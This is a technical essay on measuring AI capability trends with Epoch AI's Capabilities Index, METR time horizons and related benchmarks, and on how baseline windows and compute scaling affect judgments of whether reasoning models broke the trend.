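Epoch's index, the ECI, applies this approach to a collection of scores that keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in it. The overview adds that Google DeepMind funded the research paper but has no rights over the index. To get convenient numbers, Epoch stretches and shifts the raw scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150:

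$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20\,\frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

In the fit by Ho and colleagues, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. One raw unit is then worth about 24 ECI points. Three of the early reasoning models show how well this conversion matches the values that Epoch AI published later, after adding more data:

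| Model | Raw capability | Converted | Published ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 138.3 | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |

The levels in the two columns agree to within two points, but the step from o1-mini to o1 is 2.9 points in one and 6.0 in the other. The index is therefore more reliable for trends across many models than for the size of any single step. Epoch AI also explains that the index is fitted jointly, so new scores for one model can slightly change the published values of models whose own scores haven't changed.

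A benchmark's slope helps explain why the same advance can look large on one test and small on another. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, the same difficulty of 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. A model that goes from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

Dividing o3's gain of 4.08 logits on ARC-AGI by that test's slope gives about 19 ECI points. That is roughly a year and a half of progress at Ho and colleagues' average rate of 0.55 raw units a year, compared with 57 years when using raw percentages. The average isn't a clean baseline because it includes the reasoning models. ARC-AGI is also one of the tests in the index.

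### The Bayesian version

In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) say the change was made to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. The equation is the same, but the fit now returns a range of plausible values for each model's capability. Epoch publishes the mean and an interval containing the middle 90% of the range.

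Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because every plausible version of the scale puts them at exactly 130 and 150. The interval for any other model describes its position relative to those two. Any error in the measured distance between these two anchors grows in proportion as the scale extends beyond them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

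The Bayesian fit also treats errors differently. Least squares gives a five-point miss the same weight anywhere on the curve. The new version expects scores to vary less near the extremes, with a standard deviation of

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise at 50%. If σ_b is 10 points, the expected scatter falls to 4.4 points at a score of 95% and 2.0 points at 99%. Scores near 100% therefore carry more weight than before, and so does the rule that replaces a perfect score with 99.9%. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% taken alone would put a model 33 points above the test's difficulty, and 99.99% would put it 44 points above. A model's other scores pull that estimate back, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the choice still affects the index.

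### Whole tests instead of single questions

Classical item response theory works with a student's right or wrong answers to single questions. Epoch's index instead treats a model's average score on a whole benchmark as one observation. Ho and colleagues chose this because only averages are available for many benchmarks, and they wanted to include as wide a range of tests as possible.

One drawback is that a test's weight in the index depends on how its makers packaged the questions. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would roughly double its influence without adding any questions. In the least-squares fit, a score on MMLU's 16,000 or so questions counts as much as a score on a test with a few dozen.

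The slope of a single question describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, but the slope of a benchmark also reflects how much its questions differ in difficulty. For example, if every question in a test has a slope of 1, and half have a difficulty of −2 and half +2, a model at 0 scores 50% and a model at 2 scores 74%, as if the whole test had a slope of about 0.53. The curve for such a mixture isn't logistic either, so the equation is only an approximation for the benchmark even when it holds exactly for each question.

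### How much the results depend on the ingredients

The choice of benchmarks could bias an index. To test this, Ho and colleagues removed random subsets of their benchmarks 100 times and refitted the equation. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, close to the main estimate of 0.55, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The average rate therefore doesn't depend on a handful of tests. This check doesn't cover changes in the rate, which are more easily distorted. Random removal also can't correct a bias across the whole collection, which Ho and colleagues think probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

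Ho and colleagues also changed the benchmark that anchors the scale, and the estimates barely moved. This is weaker evidence than it may seem because, apart from the effect of the penalty term, a new anchor can only shift and stretch the scale, so it couldn't have created or removed a bend in the trend. The filter on models, however, affects which data are used. When they accepted models with fewer scores, the overall picture stayed similar, but more models got implausibly high or low capability estimates.

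Developers might also tune their models to the tests they advertise. To check, Ho and colleagues compared nine benchmarks for which at least one large developer had reported results with ten for which none had, all created since 2024. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or two to three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the same benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size (the average p-value was 0.22), so the difference isn't statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, however, the check could easily miss a real effect of this size. It also compares average levels, whereas tuning would create a false break in the trend only if it grew stronger around the time reasoning models arrived.

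For an outside comparison, Ho and colleagues turned to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest:

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The line explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same fit, the median was 62%. In the formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points using the conversion above. Epoch AI's figure at the index's launch was similar, at about 5 points per doubling.

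METR's tasks aren't among the 38 benchmarks, so this agreement isn't built into the fit. But later models do better on almost everything, and any two measures that rise over the same years will correlate. An R² of 0.85 shows that the index and the horizon rank models similarly across several years, which is only weak evidence that their trends changed slope at the same date.

### Whether one number is enough

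Most people solve nearly all of the ARC-AGI puzzles but score near chance on GPQA's science questions, while many AI models have done the opposite. No single number can rank people and these models correctly on both tests. The differences among AI models are smaller but visible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower. On GeoBench, where models work out a location from an image, Ho and colleagues find that Gemini models score higher than predicted and several Claude models score lower.

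Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some domains. A summary on its *Alexander Barry* page lists GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, at 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. The six-point gap between mathematics and software engineering is close to half a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace, so the same advance would appear months earlier in an index with more mathematics tests than in one with more coding tests.

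Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in benchmark scores a single number can capture. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, and each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed that a few of these components account for much of the variation. Within certain model families, the components rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

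In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham (2025) applied the method to the data behind the ECI. The first component gave every listed test a positive weight and captured about half of the variance. The second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data. It gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Claude models scored highest on it, and GPT-5 scored among the lowest.

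Burnham saw two possible explanations for the strong first component. Either one underlying ability drives performance on all tests, or developers work separately on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both cases. He took the second component as slight evidence for separate work, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding but its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. If he is right, a rise in the index after 2024 could reflect more work on more kinds of task as well as a more general advance.

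Component analysis needs a complete table of scores, which makes it a poor tool for joining old tests to new ones. Burnham used only models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models. Filling gaps this way tends to make the data look more orderly than they are. Component analysis also has no parameter for difficulty, so it can't account for a hard new test giving every model low scores.

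A wide range of release dates also makes the first component look stronger. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that tests whose models span many years tend to agree because the newest models beat the oldest on almost any test. Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from the scores of 19 models on five tests, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Most of the common factor remained, so the time trend alone doesn't explain it.

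Reasoning models may have weakened that common factor. On MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, Krakauer finds that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The second group has only four models, which can differ in at most three independent directions, so even random scores would give the first component at least a third of the variance. Several of these tests were also near saturation by then, so the remaining differences between models were mostly noise. A drop is what one would expect if reasoning models gained more in some areas than in others, but this one is weak evidence that they did.

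Other studies don't agree on the number of factors either. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found a single general factor.

### Difficulty measured in human time

METR takes difficulty from people instead of inferring it from the scores of AI models. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of mostly software-related tasks, runs each AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

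$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta_m(\ln h_m - \ln t)\big)$$

Here t is the human time for the task and h_m is the model's time horizon. When t equals h_m, the model has a 50% chance of success. This is almost the equation behind the ECI, with the logarithm of the horizon as capability and the logarithm of human time as difficulty, except that the slope varies by AI model instead of by test.

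If a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, its 50% horizon is one hour (the midpoint on a logarithmic scale), and β is 1. With the same 50% horizon and a β of 0.5, the 80% horizon would be under four minutes. Horizons at high success rates therefore depend heavily on the slope and on how the analyst models variation between tasks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which reanalyzes the data with item response theory, argues that the published 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten.

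The main advantage of this measure is its unit, because a horizon of two hours can be understood without comparing models. New tasks can also be put on the same scale as old ones even if no AI model has tried both, as long as people have done both. However, the measure assumes that the time a task takes people tracks its difficulty for AI. A long but routine task may be easy for a model, and a short one that depends on vision may be hard. If developers train on the kind of software tasks METR uses, the horizon can grow faster than ability in other kinds of work.

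The estimate also becomes fragile when the best models complete nearly all of the longest tasks, because few failures remain for estimating where the curve crosses 50%. *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, by a statistician who worked on METR's model, notes that modelling assumptions increasingly affect the results.

### Averages that restart

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own evaluations, uses a simpler method. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on a current set of tests. When those tests become too easy, the company replaces some of them and issues a new version. The top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 in the summer of 2026, even though the best models had improved a great deal.

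Within one version of the index, the average is easy to understand and check, as long as every model is scored on the same tests. Apart from the chosen weights, it counts a point on any test the same as a point on any other. As tests saturate, the average flattens even if models keep improving at the same rate.

Changing the version of an index can lower the scores and also widen the gap between models. Suppose an older model scores 90%, 85% and 80% on three equally weighted tests, and a newer one scores 93%, 89% and 85%. Their averages are 85 and 89, a gain of 4 points. If the first test is replaced with a harder one on which they score 30% and 50%, the averages fall to 65 and 74.7, and the gain grows to 9.7 points.

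An analyst who corrected only for the drop, by adding 20 points to every score on the new version, would see progress more than double at the date of the switch. Correcting the unit too requires at least two models scored on both versions, and preferably many more. Even then, a straight-line conversion would be only approximate, because the old average was already flattening near its ceiling.

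## Choosing the baseline years and models

Even with a single index such as the ECI, an analyst has to choose a baseline window, the part of the series that counts as the old trend. This choice determines the rate of progress r. Starting the window a year later can triple the number of years by which a model seems ahead of that trend.

### The same jump from three starting points

In December 2025 Epoch AI published ECI scores going back to December 2021, about a year further than its standard index. Suppose the baseline ends at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024 with a fixed score of 130.0. The baseline could start at GLaM (a Google model), GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The rate r is the gain between the two endpoints divided by the years between them. AI Impacts calculates rates the same way and doesn't fit a line through the points in between.

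From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score rose 4.2 points in 1.27 years, or 3.3 points a year. At that rate, the frontier would have reached 131.6 by 17 December 2024, when OpenAI released the full o1, but o1 scored 142.3. Its 12.3-point lead over Sonnet equals 3.7 years of progress at the old rate. Since o1 came out half a year after Sonnet, it was 3.2 years ahead of the trend.

| Baseline starts at | Score | Points a year | Expected by o1's release | o1 above the line | Years early |
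|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM, December 2021 | 109.0 | 8.3 | 134.1 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 118.6 | 5.0 | 132.5 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.3 | 131.6 | 10.7 | 3.2 |

Across the start dates, the height of o1 above the line varies by less than a third, while the number of years more than triples. Most of the variation in years comes from dividing by r, so the number of years alone mostly reflects the analyst's choice of start date.

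### Where the baseline ends

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is a convenient endpoint because its score is fixed, but it isn't a record in the December table, which lists Gemini 1.5 Pro higher, at 132.3, and dates it May 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one from May 2024 at 127.2 and one from September 2024 at 132.7. The December table probably put the later version's score under the earlier version's date.

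The next table shows how many years early o1 came for each of four possible endpoints. Each cell uses the rate from the starting model to the endpoint and o1's gain over the endpoint.

| Baseline ends at | From GLaM | From GPT-3.5 | From GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
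| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

One doubtful date is enough to cut the largest figure from 3.2 years to 1.3. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 134.1, has a similar effect. It was the best model up to that point without a long chain of reasoning, but it never held the overall record because o1-mini had already scored 136.4.

Ending the baseline at o1-mini shrinks the jump in two ways. It leaves only the last 5.9 points to explain, and it counts the first reasoning model as part of the old trend, which raises the rate from GPT-4 onward from 3.3 to 7.1 points a year. This baseline is reasonable for asking whether o1 should have surprised someone who had already seen o1-mini, but it makes no sense for asking whether reasoning models broke the trend, since o1-mini was one of them.

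An analyst can count o1-mini as a separate step but leave it out when calculating the old rate. At that rate, 3.3 points a year, o1-mini came 1.7 years early and o1 added another 1.5 years. The total is still 3.2 years, but each step looks about half as large as a single jump would.

### GPT-4's long lead

GPT-4 complicates all of these calculations. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of July 2026, it led the ECI for roughly a year, while the next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published in The Decoder, describes it as an outlier at launch. If a baseline starts with a model that far above the trend, its slope will be too low.

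On 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4's release, the best score in the December table was GPT-3.5's 118.6. A baseline from that score to June 2024 rises 8.9 points a year, and o1 comes 0.9 years early. If the baseline starts one day later, with GPT-4's score, it rises 3.3 points a year and o1 comes 3.2 years early. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.9, four points below the March version. A baseline starting from that score rises 8.0 points a year, and o1 is again about one year early.

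A shorter window makes this worse. Claude 3 Opus, which took the lead from GPT-4 in February 2024, scored only 0.8 points higher. With only those two models as the baseline, the same formula and table put o1 almost 19 years early. This is not a credible estimate, but it is well past AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

A baseline that ends at GPT-4 has the opposite problem. The record rose 13.4 points a year from GLaM to GPT-4, close to the pace of the later reasoning models, and on that trend o1 came half a year late. The history could then be described as fast progress, a pause while other developers caught up with GPT-4, and fast progress again, which would make the supposed break of 2024 partly a return to the earlier pace. The evidence for this is thin because it depends heavily on GLaM. If the baseline starts at GPT-3.5 instead, the rate is 7.2 points a year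 and o1 came half a year early. The scores don't rule out a pause, but a window that starts at GPT-4 can't show one because it leaves out the fast progress that came before.

### What the early scores can bear

A longer window would help, but the benchmark data from before 2023 are poor. To extend its index back to December 2021, Epoch AI had to include early models with as few as three benchmark scores, though every model it placed at the frontier had at least four. It went no further back because only two usable models remained from 2019 and 2020. The extra data hardly changed how the models ranked, but Epoch AI advises caution with individual scores from before 2023.

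To show how much this matters, the table below gives the results when the starting model's score is set to each end of its published 90% interval and every other score stays the same.

| Baseline starts at | 90% interval | Points a year | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM | 89.1 to 116.2 | 16.2 to 5.5 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 104.3 to 122.2 | 11.4 to 3.5 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| GPT-4 | 114.6 to 132.7 | 12.1 to −2.1 | 0.5 to no finite value |

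The last row has no upper limit because GPT-4 might have been at least as capable as the June 2024 Sonnet. The old rate would then be zero or negative, and progress at that rate would never have reached o1's level.

GLaM has by far the widest interval of the three, yet its slope is less uncertain than GPT-4's because its longer window spreads an error over more years. A ten-point error in the starting score changes the slope by 4 points a year for GLaM and 8 for GPT-4. Of the three starting points, GPT-3.5 gives the least uncertain slope, because its interval is about as narrow as GPT-4's and its window is a year longer.

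A longer baseline has other drawbacks, though. Models from 2021 and 2024 mostly took different tests, so placing them on one scale depends on a longer chain of links between tests. Ho and colleagues add that early models are less representative for forecasting later ones. They used data from 2023 onward for their main results. They acknowledged that choosing a cutoff added a degree of freedom and a risk of overfitting, so they also published results that included the earlier data.

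### Published rates from different windows

Using data from 2023 onward, Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Adding about 100 earlier benchmark scores lowered the estimate to 0.42, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46. The two rates are roughly 13 and 10 ECI points a year.

Including earlier data lowered the rate here but raised it in the calculation for o1. The windows end at different times. Ho and colleagues averaged over everything up to late 2025, so starting in 2023 gives the reasoning models a larger share of the window. This means neither of their figures is an estimate of the old trend.

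METR's time horizons follow the same pattern. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the number of days in which the horizon doubled, for three start dates and for two versions of its task set:

| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

If progress had followed one straight line on a logarithmic scale, the estimated doubling time would be the same for every start date, apart from noise. Both columns show faster doubling in later windows, which either a break or a smooth acceleration would produce. The top row can't properly show the effect of the new tasks, because METR didn't rerun any model from before 2023 and reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

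The middle row changed partly because METR revised old scores. On the new tasks, the horizon of the March 2023 GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the horizon of a November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6. Between the March 2023 GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the horizon doubled every 172 days by the old estimates and every 151 by the new ones. Revising GPT-4's score alone accounts for 17 of those 21 days, so remeasuring an old model can steepen a trend.

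### Splitting by type of model

A baseline window defined by dates has to end somewhere in 2024, and the result depends on which month is chosen. In September 2026 Epoch AI avoided that choice by splitting the models by type. It fitted one line to ten models that each set a record among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to thirteen reasoning models that set records from o1-mini onward. The non-reasoning line rises 6 points a year, and the reasoning line rises 14.

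By the non-reasoning line, o1 came about 1.3 years early. Epoch AI also calculated the range in which the next record on each line should fall 90% of the time. On the non-reasoning line that range reached about 138 when o1-mini appeared and 139 when o1 did. With scores of 136.6 and 142.7 in this version of the index, o1-mini fell inside the range and o1 well outside it. (Nobody could have drawn this line in December 2024, since two of its ten models came out after o1.)

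The rate of 6 points a year is nearly twice the 3.3 calculated from GPT-4 and the June 2024 Sonnet, mainly because the window is eight months longer. During those months the best non-reasoning score rose from 130.0 to 137.6, or 11 points a year. So the models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning also improved faster at about the time reasoning models arrived. Some of them may have done so partly because their training was similar to that of reasoning models. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so good at software engineering that people suspected reinforcement learning. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI warned that the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't perfectly clean.

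Splitting models by type also doesn't show what would have happened if reasoning models had never been invented. From late 2024, developers probably put much of their best work into reasoning models, so the non-reasoning models released after that may understate what the older approach could have achieved. They may also overstate it if developers trained them on the output of reasoning models.

Epoch AI classified the models by hand, counting every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. The non-reasoning group therefore leaves out later models that answer without a long chain of working, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2, which was released in July 2025 and scored 140.6. Including Kimi K2 would raise the group's rate between endpoints only slightly, from 5.8 points a year (GPT-4 to GPT-4.5) to 6.2 (GPT-4 to Kimi K2).

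The starting model matters far more. Epoch AI's data for this analysis began in January 2023, and the first model to lead it was Meta's LLaMA-65B, released that February, with a score of 109.7. Measured from that first record to GPT-4.5, the non-reasoning rate would be 13.9 points a year, almost the same as for reasoning models. Epoch AI started at GPT-4 instead because it judged that to be the first frontier model in the data. The judgment is sound, since GPT-3.5 had scored about 119 a year before LLaMA-65B appeared. Any rule that selects record-setting models has to account for models released before the data begins, or it will count an ordinary model as a leader.

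Epoch AI's two analyses differ less in the rate after the break than in the rate before it. The December 2025 test for a breakpoint gave about 15 points a year after the break, up from 8, and the September 2026 split gave 14, up from 6. Progress was faster after the break in both, but the ratio between the rates was less than 2 in the first analysis and more than 2 in the second, mostly because the second had a lower baseline rate.

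### Which models count as the frontier

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI built the frontier series in four ways. The default is the usual series of record scores at release. The second keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants. The other two turn the records into daily values: one carries the best score forward until a new model beats it, and the other draws a straight line from each record to the next.

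Record scores at release are easy to collect, but their dates cluster. From GPT-4 to the June 2024 Sonnet, the series has five models if Gemini 1.5 Pro is given its later date, and four of them fall between late February and late June 2024. A least-squares line weights each release equally, so its slope depends on how those four compare with the only earlier model, GPT-4. The slope is 2.4 points a year, which puts o1 5.1 years ahead of the line, compared with 3.2 years for a line drawn through only the endpoints.

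Comparing only named flagship models avoids some of that crowding. Excluding minor variants would probably drop o1-mini, which removes a step between Sonnet and o1 and makes the jump look larger. A flagship series can also include models that set no record. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored 143.1 in May 2025, when o3 had already reached 146.8. The selection also depends partly on the companies rather than the analyst, because they decide which models get a new number.

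Carrying the best score forward measures what the public could use on a given day, but a change in how often developers release models can look like a change in the pace of progress. Suppose developers' unreleased models improve by 10 points a year, and the developers release one every January for two years and one every quarter after that. Averaged over each year, the best public score is 0, 10, 23.75 and 33.75. The yearly gains are 10, 13.75 and 10, so progress seems to speed up in the third year even though only the release schedule changed. Drawing straight lines between releases removes this effect, which is why Epoch AI included the interpolated series.

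Luck still affects the record line after interpolation. If each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of four equally capable models will score about 2.1 points too high on average, and the best of twelve about 3.3. A more crowded field therefore raises the record line slightly even if no model is better. The field did become crowded. The Decoder counts 17 changes of leader since Claude 3 Opus took the top spot from GPT-4, with leaders holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

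Both effects lift the line once. They could look like a lasting change of slope only if releases kept getting more frequent, or the field more crowded, year after year. They therefore cast more doubt on claims of a two- or three-point jump in level than on claims of a doubled rate that has lasted two years. Epoch AI found that its broad conclusions held for all four series.

Daily series make a small data set look large. The year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus becomes more than 300 daily values, all of which come from two scores. A standard error calculated as if those days were independent would be far too small. To check whether its results were stable, Epoch AI removed single models from the release series but whole blocks of consecutive days from the daily series.

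### Setting the window before looking at the answer

Ideally, an analyst writes down the start date, the end date and the rule for choosing models before seeing the new scores. That is no longer possible for 2024, because analysts already know when reasoning models arrived. Ho and colleagues tested a forecast from September 2024 and said they had picked the date to fall right at the introduction of reasoning models, which made it in some sense "maximally pessimistic". A partial remedy is to use a window chosen for another purpose, such as the January 2023 start of the standard ECI, and to explain any departure from it.

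Reporting several windows also helps, including at least one that starts before GPT-4. It is useful to give the points above the line alongside the years ahead of it, because the points change much less from window to window. With the June 2024 Sonnet as the endpoint, a report could fairly say that o1 scored 8 to 11 points above the old line, or arrived one to three years early, and that the higher figures come from starting at GPT-4.

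The result should also reflect the uncertainty in the early scores. In September 2026, Epoch AI refit its lines to 500 resampled versions of the index, so that the uncertainty in GPT-4's score was included in the uncertainty of the slope. The same approach works for a calculation between two endpoints, by repeatedly drawing a plausible score for each model and recomputing the rate and the gap. If some draws give a rate near or below zero, the average number of years is meaningless, and the gap should be reported in points instead. For o1, that gap is positive at both ends of every interval in the table of starting scores, and it is smallest, at 4.3 points, when GLaM's score is 89.1.

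## Plotting against release date or against compute

Each of those baselines measures progress per year. On a chart with release dates along the bottom, a break means that progress sped up, whatever the reason. Developers may have found a better way to train models, or they may have used far more computation with the old method. To tell these apart, an analyst can plot against training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train each model. A break on that chart means that a given amount of compute began to produce more capability.

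### A line for each way of training

Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute with a straight line:

$$C = k\ln F + b$$

C is a model's capability on the raw scale, where one unit is about 24 ECI points, and F is its training compute. The slope k sets how much capability rises with compute, and b depends on the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained in the same way, and it averages 0.168 across three families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). At this slope, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points, and twice as much adds about 3 points.

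A new method that helps models of every size equally raises b, which moves the whole line up. Among record-setting models, b rose by about 0.3 units a year, so a typical new record lies above the line for older models even without a break in the trend. A break would mean that b began to rise faster.

Progress per year then has two parts:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = k\,\frac{d\ln F}{dt} + \frac{db}{dt}$$

The frontier gained 0.55 units a year. Better methods accounted for 0.3 of that, leaving about 0.25 for compute, which at k = 0.168 means that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. If developers had raised this to 20-fold in 2024, while k and the rate of improvement in methods stayed the same, progress would have sped up to 0.8 units a year and the date chart would show a clear bend. If compute had instead stopped growing and b had begun to rise by 0.55 units a year, the date chart would show an unbroken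 line, even though methods were improving almost twice as fast as before.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary language model, on 26 December 2024. It released R1, made by training the same base model to reason, 25 days later. Epoch AI gives V3 an ECI of 133.1 and R1 an ECI of 139.7, and the 90% intervals don't overlap.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 took similar amounts of training compute. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that pre-training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on six operations per parameter per token, 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. The compute for R1's extra training is less certain. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg judged that OpenAI's early reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute than the models they were built from. If R1 took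 20% more than V3, its total was about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At k = 0.168, 20% more compute should add 0.7 ECI points, but R1 gained 6.6 over V3. DeepSeek would have needed about five times V3's compute to gain that much with the old method. Almost all of the gain is therefore a rise in b, and R1 appears almost directly above V3 on a compute chart.

R1 doesn't appear on a chart of records by date because it didn't beat the 142.7 that OpenAI's o1 had scored a month earlier. An analyst who keeps only record-setting models loses one of the best-documented comparisons of a reasoning model with its predecessor.

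The comparison still has flaws. Ho and Berg point out that DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reasoning training, so the gap probably understates the full gain. The scores are also uncertain. Depending on where each score falls within its interval, the gap ranges from 1.7 points, equivalent to 1.5 times the compute, to 12.2 points, equivalent to 21 times.

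### Converting o1's gain into compute

The same relation gives the extra compute that an older model would need to match a newer one:

$$\frac{F_{\text{needed}}}{F_{\text{old}}} = e^{(C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}})/k}$$

GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, has a capability of 1.77 in the fit by Ho and colleagues, and o1 at its high reasoning setting has 2.28. At k = 0.168, the difference of 0.51 units is equivalent to multiplying GPT-4o's training compute by 21, but this multiple is very sensitive to k. LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12. A line through every model with a compute estimate gives 0.22, which is probably too high because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes some of the gains from better methods.

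Part of the gain would have happened anyway, because methods improve every year and the full o1 came out seven months after the first GPT-4o. The table below divides out that progress, using the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues found with each value of k.

| k | Compute needed to match o1 | Seven months of ordinary progress | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 70 times | 7.3 times | 10 times |
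| 0.168 | 21 times | 2.9 times | 7 times |
| 0.22 | 10 times | 1.8 times | 6 times |

The first column of results spans a factor of seven, but the last spans less than a factor of two. A low k makes o1's gain look enormous, but it also makes every other improvement in methods look large. The remaining figures may be too low, because the ordinary rates come from data that include reasoning models. They may also be slightly too high, because they assume o1 used no more training compute than GPT-4o. If o1 used 20% more, each figure falls by a sixth.

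The rate of ordinary progress is the bigger uncertainty. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Seven months of progress at the rates in that interval would reduce the central estimate of 21 times to an unexplained factor of between 2 and 14. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even faster rate, which would leave a factor of less than 2. However, it measures how quickly later models match an existing capability with less compute, which can be much easier than reaching a new capability first. Judging by compute alone, o1's methods were probably ahead of the trend, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

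The calculation also assumes that reasoning training raises b and leaves k unchanged. Its benefit might instead grow with scale, as the advantage of transformers, the design behind today's language models, over older LSTMs did in an experiment Ho describes. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. DeepSeek trained with a fraction of OpenAI's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, and its gain from reasoning training was equivalent to using about 5 times as much compute, compared with 21 times for OpenAI's o1. But V3's head start from distillation or noise in the scores could also explain that difference.

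### GPT-4.5 and the limits of ordinary training

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows roughly what more compute could do without reasoning training. It used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, five points below o1, which had come out two months earlier.

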